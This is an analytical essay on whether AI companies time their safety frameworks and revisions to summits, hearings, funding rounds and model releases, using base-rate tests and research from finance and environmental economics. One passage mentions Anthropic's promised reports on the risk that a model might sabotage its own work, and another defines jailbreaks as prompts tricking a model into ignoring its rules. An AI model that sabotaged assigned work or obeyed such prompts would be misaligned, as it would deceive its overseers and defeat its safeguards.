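An analyst who counts summits, hearings, votes, new laws and several companies' funding rounds could easily list twenty events a year. With a 29-day window around each event, about ten of twelve randomly dated publications would fall near at least one, and there would be about an 8% chance that all twelve did. Finding that most publications fall near some event is therefore very weak evidence that they cluster more than chance would produce. If the analyst names one summit in advance, only about one publication in twelve should fall near it by chance, so a cluster there can be strong evidence.

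Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, derived essentially the same formula to study whether floods trigger epidemics. They also explained that it becomes unreliable when events bunch together, as real events often do, because it assumes that events are spread at random. In February 2026, for example, the New Delhi summit, Anthropic's funding round and the release of its model Claude Opus 4.6 all fell within two weeks. The 29-day windows around these events overlap, so they cover 43 days instead of 87, and the formula overstates the base rate. An analyst should instead count the days the actual calendar covers, or simulate thousands of random calendars to see how often they produce the observed pattern.

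### The twelve first frameworks

The Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 is the best candidate for a test because the window did not have to be chosen after the publication dates were known. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), published in January, already gave the summit as the deadline for the Seoul signatories. The test below uses the 14 days up to and including 10 February.

METR lists twelve companies with frameworks. By Zhu's dates, the first came out on 19 September 2023 and the last on 17 February 2025, a span of 518 days. This is the shortest period that contains all twelve, and a longer one would make a cluster before Paris look even less likely. The chance that a random date in this period falls in the window is

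p = 14/518 = 1/37, or about 2.7%.

Chance would therefore put 12 × 1/37, or about 0.3, of the twelve publications in the window. In fact there were five, including xAI's draft. The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly K hits among twelve independent dates, and for five it is

792 × (1/37)^5 × (36/37)^7 ≈ 0.0000094.

The 792 is the number of ways to choose which five of the twelve companies fall in the window. Adding the much smaller probabilities of six or more companies doing so gives 0.0000097, or about 1 in 103,000.

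The result does not depend much on the details:

| Test | Observed | Expected by chance | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days to the summit's opening | 5 of 12 | 0.3 | 1 in 103,000 |
| 15 days, including the summit's second day | 6 of 12 | 0.3 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| Four weeks to the opening | 5 of 12 | 0.6 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 14 days, only companies that first published after the Seoul summit | 5 of 9 | 0.5 | 1 in 26,000 |

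The second row adds Cohere, whose framework is dated 11 February. The last row leaves out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published before the deadline existed, and shortens the period to match.

These numbers rule out that the companies picked their dates at random and independently of one another. The shared deadline is enough to explain the clustering, but the numbers don't show what caused it.

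The tiny probabilities also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the five dates as if each company had chosen independently, but a single agreement influenced all five.

### Model releases and revisions

Revisions provide a better test of motive than first frameworks because most revisions had no agreed deadline. They also make it possible to test whether model releases explain the timing better than political and financial events do.

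The next table covers the seven revisions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made to their voluntary frameworks through February 2026. A release counts if the company announced a new or upgraded version of one of its leading general models. The events are the AI summits, the dates when the EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's Senate Bill 53 began to apply, and the company's own fundraising.

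| Revision | Nearest release by the same company | Nearest listed event |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, **7 days later** | Amazon's second investment, 38 days later |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, **1 day later** | Paris summit, **6 days later** |
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35 days earlier | Funding round, 28 days earlier |
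| OpenAI 2, 15 April 2025 | o3, **1 day later** | SoftBank round, 15 days earlier |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, **8 days later** | Funding round, 72 days earlier |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 57 days later | EU duties for general-purpose models, 51 days earlier |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, **7 days earlier** | New Delhi summit, **5 days earlier** |

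Gaps of 14 days or less are in bold. Five of the seven revisions came that close to a release. Two of those five also came that close to a listed event, and no revision was close to an event alone.

Releases were also more frequent than the listed events, which gave them more chances to match. Each company released a leading model roughly six times a year, so the formula gives a base rate of about 39% and an expected 2.7 matches. The chance of five or more matches is about 9%. The listed events came four or five times a year per company, so about two matches would be expected by chance, and two were observed. Releases therefore predict these revisions somewhat better than political and financial events do, but seven revisions are too few to be sure.

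The advantage also depends on which releases count. If only new model generations count, and not upgrades, then only OpenAI's revision and Anthropic's May 2025 revision fall within 14 days of a release. A longer list of events would also narrow the advantage. For example, California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 a week after Google DeepMind's September revision.

Researchers who study releases for other purposes don't agree on a list either. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses 47 models from eight companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), with data from January 2024 to April 2026, uses 29 release dates from five leading developers and 36 from other providers, or about 28 a year in total. By the formula, 90% of random dates would fall within two weeks of one of these releases, although the true share is lower because releases bunch too. For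 example, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Chinese developers timing releases for the Lunar New Year holiday, when people spend more time online. With so many releases, anyone who uses one to explain a safety publication should count only those by the same company, as the table does.

The order of the dates is more informative than how close together they are. Four of the five revisions near a release came one to eight days before it. *Real Option AI* (2025), a theoretical model of how companies schedule releases, predicts instead that companies disclose less about performance and safety just before a major release, then sharply more when it happens. That prediction may hold for test results, which a company normally publishes with the AI model. But a framework contains the rules for releasing an AI model, so a company that wants to change those rules has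 to do so before the release.

The release explanation does not rule out self-interest. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the May 2025 revision narrowed the security requirements of ASL-3, a set of stronger safeguards that Anthropic first used for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. It argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risk. Even if that is right, the approaching release gave Anthropic a practical reason to settle the requirement in its own favour. A critic should find this date more interesting than most of those near summits.

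A one-year review would explain the date of the October 2024 revision without reference to the model that followed a week later. The revision came about a year after the first version, and Anthropic presented it as a chance to apply what it had learned in that year. For example, it had finished its latest round of tests three days late under a rule requiring them every three months. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the old schedule had led to rushed work.

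Sometimes a company says that a publication is tied to a model release. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk that a model might sabotage its work for every new model that was clearly more capable. It released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published the report on 10 February. That was nine days before the New Delhi summit and in the same month as the $30 billion funding round, so the report would count as a hit for both, but the release made it due regardless of either event.

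The table stops in February 2026 because Anthropic then began revising its policy too often for this method to work. The windows around its four revisions between 2 April and 8 July cover about 90% of the days from mid-March to late July, so nearly any release, hearing or filing in that period would fall within one. For these revisions, the company's explanations are more useful than the dates. For example, it made the April changes partly because readers had found two passages in version 3.0 unclear.

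### How false patterns arise

An analyst who chooses the window after seeing the dates can nearly always find a pattern. The OpenAI revision and the SoftBank round were 15 days apart, so a critic would be tempted to use a 15-day limit and a defender a 14-day one. Trying several combinations of window length and event type has the same effect. Three window lengths and four kinds of events give twelve possible tests. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. These tests would overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

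Critics also tend to collect only the publications that appeared near an event. Such a list can't be used to estimate how often publications appear near events, because it omits the ones that didn't. The calculation should include the seven frameworks published outside the two weeks before the Paris summit as well as the five published within them.

Events that drew no publication are even easier to overlook, so Donges and colleagues separately calculate the share of outcomes that follow a possible trigger and the share of triggers that are followed by an outcome. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind published a new or revised framework within 14 days of three of the four AI summits, but that amounts to three of the twelve possible combinations of company and summit. None of the three companies published the full text of a framework within two weeks of Bletchley, and OpenAI did not do so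 for any summit.

Counting linked documents separately can exaggerate the evidence for clustering. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published its new policy, a roadmap and a risk report together. A random date has an 8% chance of falling within two weeks of a named summit, however many documents the company publishes that day. Treating the three documents as independent would mean multiplying three 8% chances together, giving a misleading probability of about 1 in 2,000.

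Automated collection can make this worse. Zhu's collection has three entries for Naver's first framework, all dated 17 June 2024, because the company published it in different languages and on different sites. It also records nine cases in which a company replaced a file without changing its version number. In one case, on 13 February 2025, two days after the Paris summit ended, Google DeepMind replaced its framework with a copy that corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname. A program that counted every new file would log this as a safety publication near a summit.

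### A better test

An analyst could avoid most of these errors by fixing the rules before the next summit. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes this for experiments that use language models. Researchers would publish their plan before a model exists, then run the analysis on that model once it is released. For publication dates, the analyst would specify the companies, the events, the window, which date to use for each document, and how to group related documents. This would be slow, because summits have come only every six to twelve months and a single one provides little data.

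The plan should also distinguish between kinds of publications. Durante and Zhuravskaya found that the timing of attacks with heavy weapons, which were more likely to kill civilians and attract bad coverage, was linked to the news schedule. They found no such link for urgent operations, which the military could not easily postpone. If AI companies time their publications for attention, essays and pledges should cluster around events more than incident reports do, because incident reports are harder to delay.

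Companies might also publish stricter rules just before a summit to get credit for them, and looser rules when journalists are busy elsewhere to avoid notice. Of the 306 significant changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. A test that counts every revision as an attempt to look responsible would therefore misclassify many of them, and the two kinds of timing could cancel out when all revisions are counted together.

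## What a publication date can show about purpose

Even when chance cannot explain a cluster of publication dates, the cluster does not show what the companies wanted. Arguments about purpose often merge three questions that can have unrelated answers: why a document exists, why it contains what it does, and why it came out on that day.

Anthropic published its first scaling policy on 19 September 2023, six days before Amazon announced its investment in the company. The policy exists partly because Holden Karnofsky, who had not yet joined Anthropic, worked with METR that year to develop and promote the idea of such policies, as he recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some of its content probably has the same origin, since Karnofsky writes that he and METR proposed commitments based on what would keep risks low, and that he expected companies to object to anything they could not achieve.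 This history helps explain why the policy exists and what it says, but not why Anthropic published it on that date.

A publication date is most directly evidence of why a company chose that day. It can also help explain why a document exists if an event created the need for it, as the Paris deadline did for several companies. It reveals little about the document's content, because a company could usually publish the same text in another week.

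A document's wording and the accounts of insiders are better guides to its content than its publication date. Stelling and colleagues concluded from the wording of twelve frameworks that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold those companies to account. Former employees can also compare a document with what they remember. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of using a new post to rewrite its safety history (Fortune, 2025). His complaint did not depend on when OpenAI published the post.

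### How far a date should change an opinion

The likelihood ratio shows how much a date should count. It is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another, and it turns the odds somebody gave before seeing the date into the odds afterwards:

**odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio**

The probabilities in the following examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

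Suppose a company agrees to publish a framework by a summit and does so on time. If the framework is a working plan that staff use to make decisions, the chance of timely publication might be 0.8, because careful work sometimes runs late. If it is positioning, the chance might be 0.9. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so meeting the deadline is almost no evidence either way. Somebody who thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the probability of positioning at 1.125/2.125, or 53%.

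Suppose a company with no deadline makes a safety announcement on the eve of a hearing. If it chose the day for an unrelated reason, the chance of picking that day might be 0.05. If it chose the day because of the hearing, the chance might be 0.30, since it could also have picked the morning of the hearing or a day earlier in the week. The ratio of 6 raises the probability that the company chose the day because of the hearing from 50% to 86%, which is fairly strong evidence, but only about why it chose the day.

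To infer the purpose of the whole document from its publication date, a critic also has to estimate how often companies time working plans to hearings. Suppose they time all positioning documents and four out of five working plans that way. The chance of publication on the eve of a hearing is then 0.30 for a positioning document and 0.25 for a working plan, so a critic who started at even odds would raise the probability of positioning to only 55%.

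| Claim | Chance of the date if the claim is false | Chance if it is true | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A framework published by an agreed deadline is positioning | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.125 | 53% |
| A company chose the eve of a hearing because of the hearing | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | 86% |
| A document published on the eve of a hearing is positioning | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 55% |

If companies timed only one working plan in five to a hearing, the last result would rise to 75%. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders is about how often companies time working plans this way. A critic who treats a well-chosen date as proof of an empty document assumes that people with a real plan would not choose its date carefully.

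The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. With a ratio of 6, a critic who was already 80% sure that the company chose the day because of the hearing should become 96% sure, while a defender who began at 10% should move to 40%. They would still disagree, though both had reasoned correctly from the same date. The ratio is smaller for a company that publishes constantly, because it is more likely to publish on the eve of a hearing by accident. If that chance were 0.15, someone who began at 50% would move only to 67%.

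### Mixed purposes inside companies

Companies probably time many of their working plans to public events, because the people who write a document are seldom the only ones who decide when it comes out. For example, safety researchers might have a draft that lawyers and product managers keep sending back. The researchers could use an upcoming summit that the chief executive cares about to get the draft approved, after compromising with the lawyers on its wording. Communications staff would then choose the morning likely to bring the most coverage. The date would reflect a wish for publicity, even though the document exists because of the researchers. This example is hypothetical, but first-hand accounts make it plausible.

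Karnofsky's account is the most detailed. He had three main goals for scaling policies: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. The first goal depends on publicity, because a company that has announced a standard would be embarrassed to fall short of it, so its staff have a reason to meet it.

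Karnofsky gives the example of Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Anthropic had to build filters into its production systems, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get partner companies to run the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very much like the policy. Staff who discuss loosening the filters often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update of a public report.

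If this is right, the policy worked partly because of the wish to look responsible. Evidence that Anthropic wanted attention for the policy would then be no reason to doubt that it was a working plan. Karnofsky is defending a policy he helped to invent, but he also admits failures. He worries that the old policy drew effort towards a few conspicuous security measures and away from many small improvements.

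A sincere author may also want politicians to read a document because it could help them regulate, which is the opposite of the motive critics suspect. The essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that voluntary action is not enough and that scaling policies make effective regulation easier, partly by giving governments information about existing practices. Karnofsky similarly observed that politicians find it much easier to require what companies already do. Publishing just before a hearing would suit an author with this aim as well as one who hoped to persuade legislators that no law was necessary.

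Employees of the same company may not agree on what a document is for. Karnofsky writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of scaling policies. But in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he could not recall encountering such promises. Both accounts may be accurate, in which case there is no single answer to what Anthropic meant by the policy.

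Companies sometimes act in response to their own staff. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter noting that those companies might be close to automating AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it, as Mowshowitz described in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An analyst who looked only for events near the endorsements could easily miss the employees' role. The signatories also called for the ability to pace the frontier, the phrase Amodei used in the title of his September essay, which suggests another reason for the essay besides Anthropic's listing.

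### Research on timing in other industries

Economists have studied whether companies restrain themselves to prevent legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this as a three-stage game in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998). Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a stricter law. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

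When consumers find it so hard to organise that no law threatens the firms, the firms cut nothing. As organising gets easier, they cut just enough that lobbying isn't worth the consumers' trouble. If it becomes very easy, the necessary cuts may cost the firms more than fighting the law, and they may stop making voluntary cuts. Firms should therefore restrain themselves more as the threat of legislation grows, up to a point.

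Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in American states. Total releases fell by 40% from 1987 to 1992, although the chemicals were, by their account, unregulated. They measured the threat of legislation by membership per thousand residents in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. People who care about pollution may prefer to live in clean states, so the economists first estimated membership from factors such as education and voting, then compared the estimates with releases per dollar of industrial output. The average state had 2.2 members per thousand residents, and one additional member per thousand was associated with releases about 5% below average.

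The link was statistically significant but modest, and membership is an indirect measure of a political threat. Other causes, such as more recycling and expected air pollution rules, may also have helped reduce releases. The study compares states and years, so it does not show that firms picked particular days.

Firms can make real improvements for self-interested reasons. In the model, firms cut pollution only to protect their profits, yet under certain conditions consumers end up better off than if they had lobbied for a law. Innes and Sam (2008) found something similar in the 33/50 program, in which more than 1,200 firms pledged to reduce their releases of 17 chemicals. Firms joined partly because they expected less scrutiny from regulators, and pollution fell.

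The model assumes that firms' voluntary pollution cuts are binding, for example because the firms have built cleaner technology into their factories. Maxwell and colleagues note that the cuts would otherwise have no strategic effect. This assumption fits AI companies badly, because an AI company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes. Legislators therefore have less reason to accept the framework as a substitute for a law, though a company may still hope that they will.

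Finance researchers have studied the choice of day. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, examined 143,583 earnings announcements by American companies between January 1995 and June 2006, of which 5.7% came on a Friday. They suspected that investors pay less attention just before the weekend. They compared each announcement's earnings with analysts' forecasts, then measured how far the share price moved immediately and over the following weeks. The immediate response to Friday announcements was 15% weaker, and the delayed response was 70% stronger.

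This gives managers who care about the short-term share price a reason to publish bad news on a Friday, because they benefit if investors react slowly. Managers who care only about the long term have no reason to prefer any day. In an earlier version of the study, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet found that earnings announced on Fridays were 45% more likely to fall short of forecasts.

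Later researchers disputed the explanation. In *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, Vedrashko (2016) described a test he ran with Roni Michaely and Amir Rubin. They compared companies that had made at least one Friday announcement with companies that had made none. Investors reacted less to the first group on every day of the week. Within that group, Friday announcements got the same response as those on other days, so the weak reaction was due to the kind of company that announces on Fridays rather than the day.

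deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, measured attention more directly. According to Simmons (2014), in *Ed deHaan*, they used more than 120,000 announcements from 2000 to 2011 and counted news articles, Google searches and downloads of company filings, as well as how quickly analysts updated their forecasts. Attention was lower after trading hours and on days when many companies reported, but not on Fridays. Companies nevertheless released worse news at all three times. Managers may therefore time announcements for an advantage that does not exist, which means that a badly chosen date is no proof of innocence.

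Much of this applies to AI companies. deHaan told Simmons that "we can't know what a firm's intention was in any specific case", even though managers as a group seem to hide bad news. Companies often move their announcements for harmless reasons, so a strategic change is hard to distinguish from a harmless one. Researchers with more than 120,000 dates cannot identify the motive behind any one of them, and a critic with a few dozen safety publications has even less evidence.

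Vedrashko's method would also improve arguments about AI. Researchers should compare a company's announcements near hearings with the same company's other announcements, since companies that publish near hearings may simply publish more overall, or employ more people to deal with governments. But finance researchers can use analysts' forecasts to measure how bad the news is, while safety publications have no equivalent, so somebody has to judge whether a revised framework is stricter or looser.

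Researchers who did infer opportunism used more than dates. *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016) found robust evidence of opportunism only for announcements on Friday evenings. Those announcements contained the worst news, and insiders then traded shares in the direction of that news. The trading makes the case much stronger because it shows people profiting from the delay.

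### Evidence that separates the explanations better

Evidence helps show why a company published a safety document if it is much more likely to exist when the document is a working plan than when it is positioning, or the reverse. Four kinds of evidence do this better than publication dates.

A company may have used its rules before it published them, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 before the Bletchley summit suggest. A plan in regular use also needs somebody in charge of it. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive risk officer in the twelve frameworks. Only Anthropic's described a similar position in detail, and eight companies scored zero. Some of those eight may have such a person and not mention it, so their scores don't prove that nobody is responsible, but they are a reason to ask.

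Commitments that cost money or delay a release are also informative, because a company that wanted only good publicity would look for an easier way to get it. OpenAI made this kind of sacrifice when it paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. But a delay can itself attract attention, which weakens this evidence. When OpenAI held back its early language model GPT-2 and showed a demonstration version to selected news outlets, some critics asked whether the warning was a publicity stunt, as Fortune recalled. OpenAI released the full model months later. Drawbacks that few outsiders notice, such as customer complaints about Anthropic's filters, are harder to explain as advertising.

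What a company does after an event shows whether it keeps its promises once attention has faded. OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT 13 days after the Senate hearing, meeting the deadline it had set. Outsiders can also look for broken promises. In *Open Letter Background Information*, the campaign group PauseAI accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the promise to assess a model's risks before deployment.

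Research on other industries suggests when companies are likely to keep their promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that organisations were more likely to keep promises to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Organisations with poor compliance records were less likely to keep them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short also found that voluntary disclosure reliably signals future compliance only for some facilities.

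This makes it harder to infer a company's motives from whether it kept a promise, because a company under close observation may keep one it made purely for show. OpenAI was under legal pressure when it launched the parental controls, so its punctuality is weaker evidence of its motives than it would have been without that pressure. The finding is still encouraging for anyone who cares mainly about results. Ruvinsky reports in *Virtue or Else* that Short thinks activists can watch companies as well as regulators do. Groups that check safety promises may therefore improve compliance whatever the companies intended.

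The later weakening of a safety policy is the most disputed kind of evidence. xAI removed specific thresholds from its framework after Grok 4 had exceeded them, as one would expect if the company had never planned to act on them. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky took this as confirmation that the scaling policy had always been empty. His comment was quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and another participant asked where he had called the policy empty in advance. The request was reasonable, because a prediction made in 2023 would be much better evidence than a judgement made after the change.

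A company can also use a plan, learn that part of it was a mistake, and weaken the plan for that reason. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic did this, and the work on jailbreaks suggests that the policy had affected decisions before the revision. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from retreat unless companies publish a record of their changes and the reasons for them.

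Karnofsky expects a company that made a commitment only to look good to keep it until it would clearly restrict the company. So the most revealing date is when a promise would first have forced a company to delay a model or spend heavily on safeguards. An analyst could compare the timing of each revision with that date instead of with the nearest summit, but would often need the company's internal test results to identify the date.
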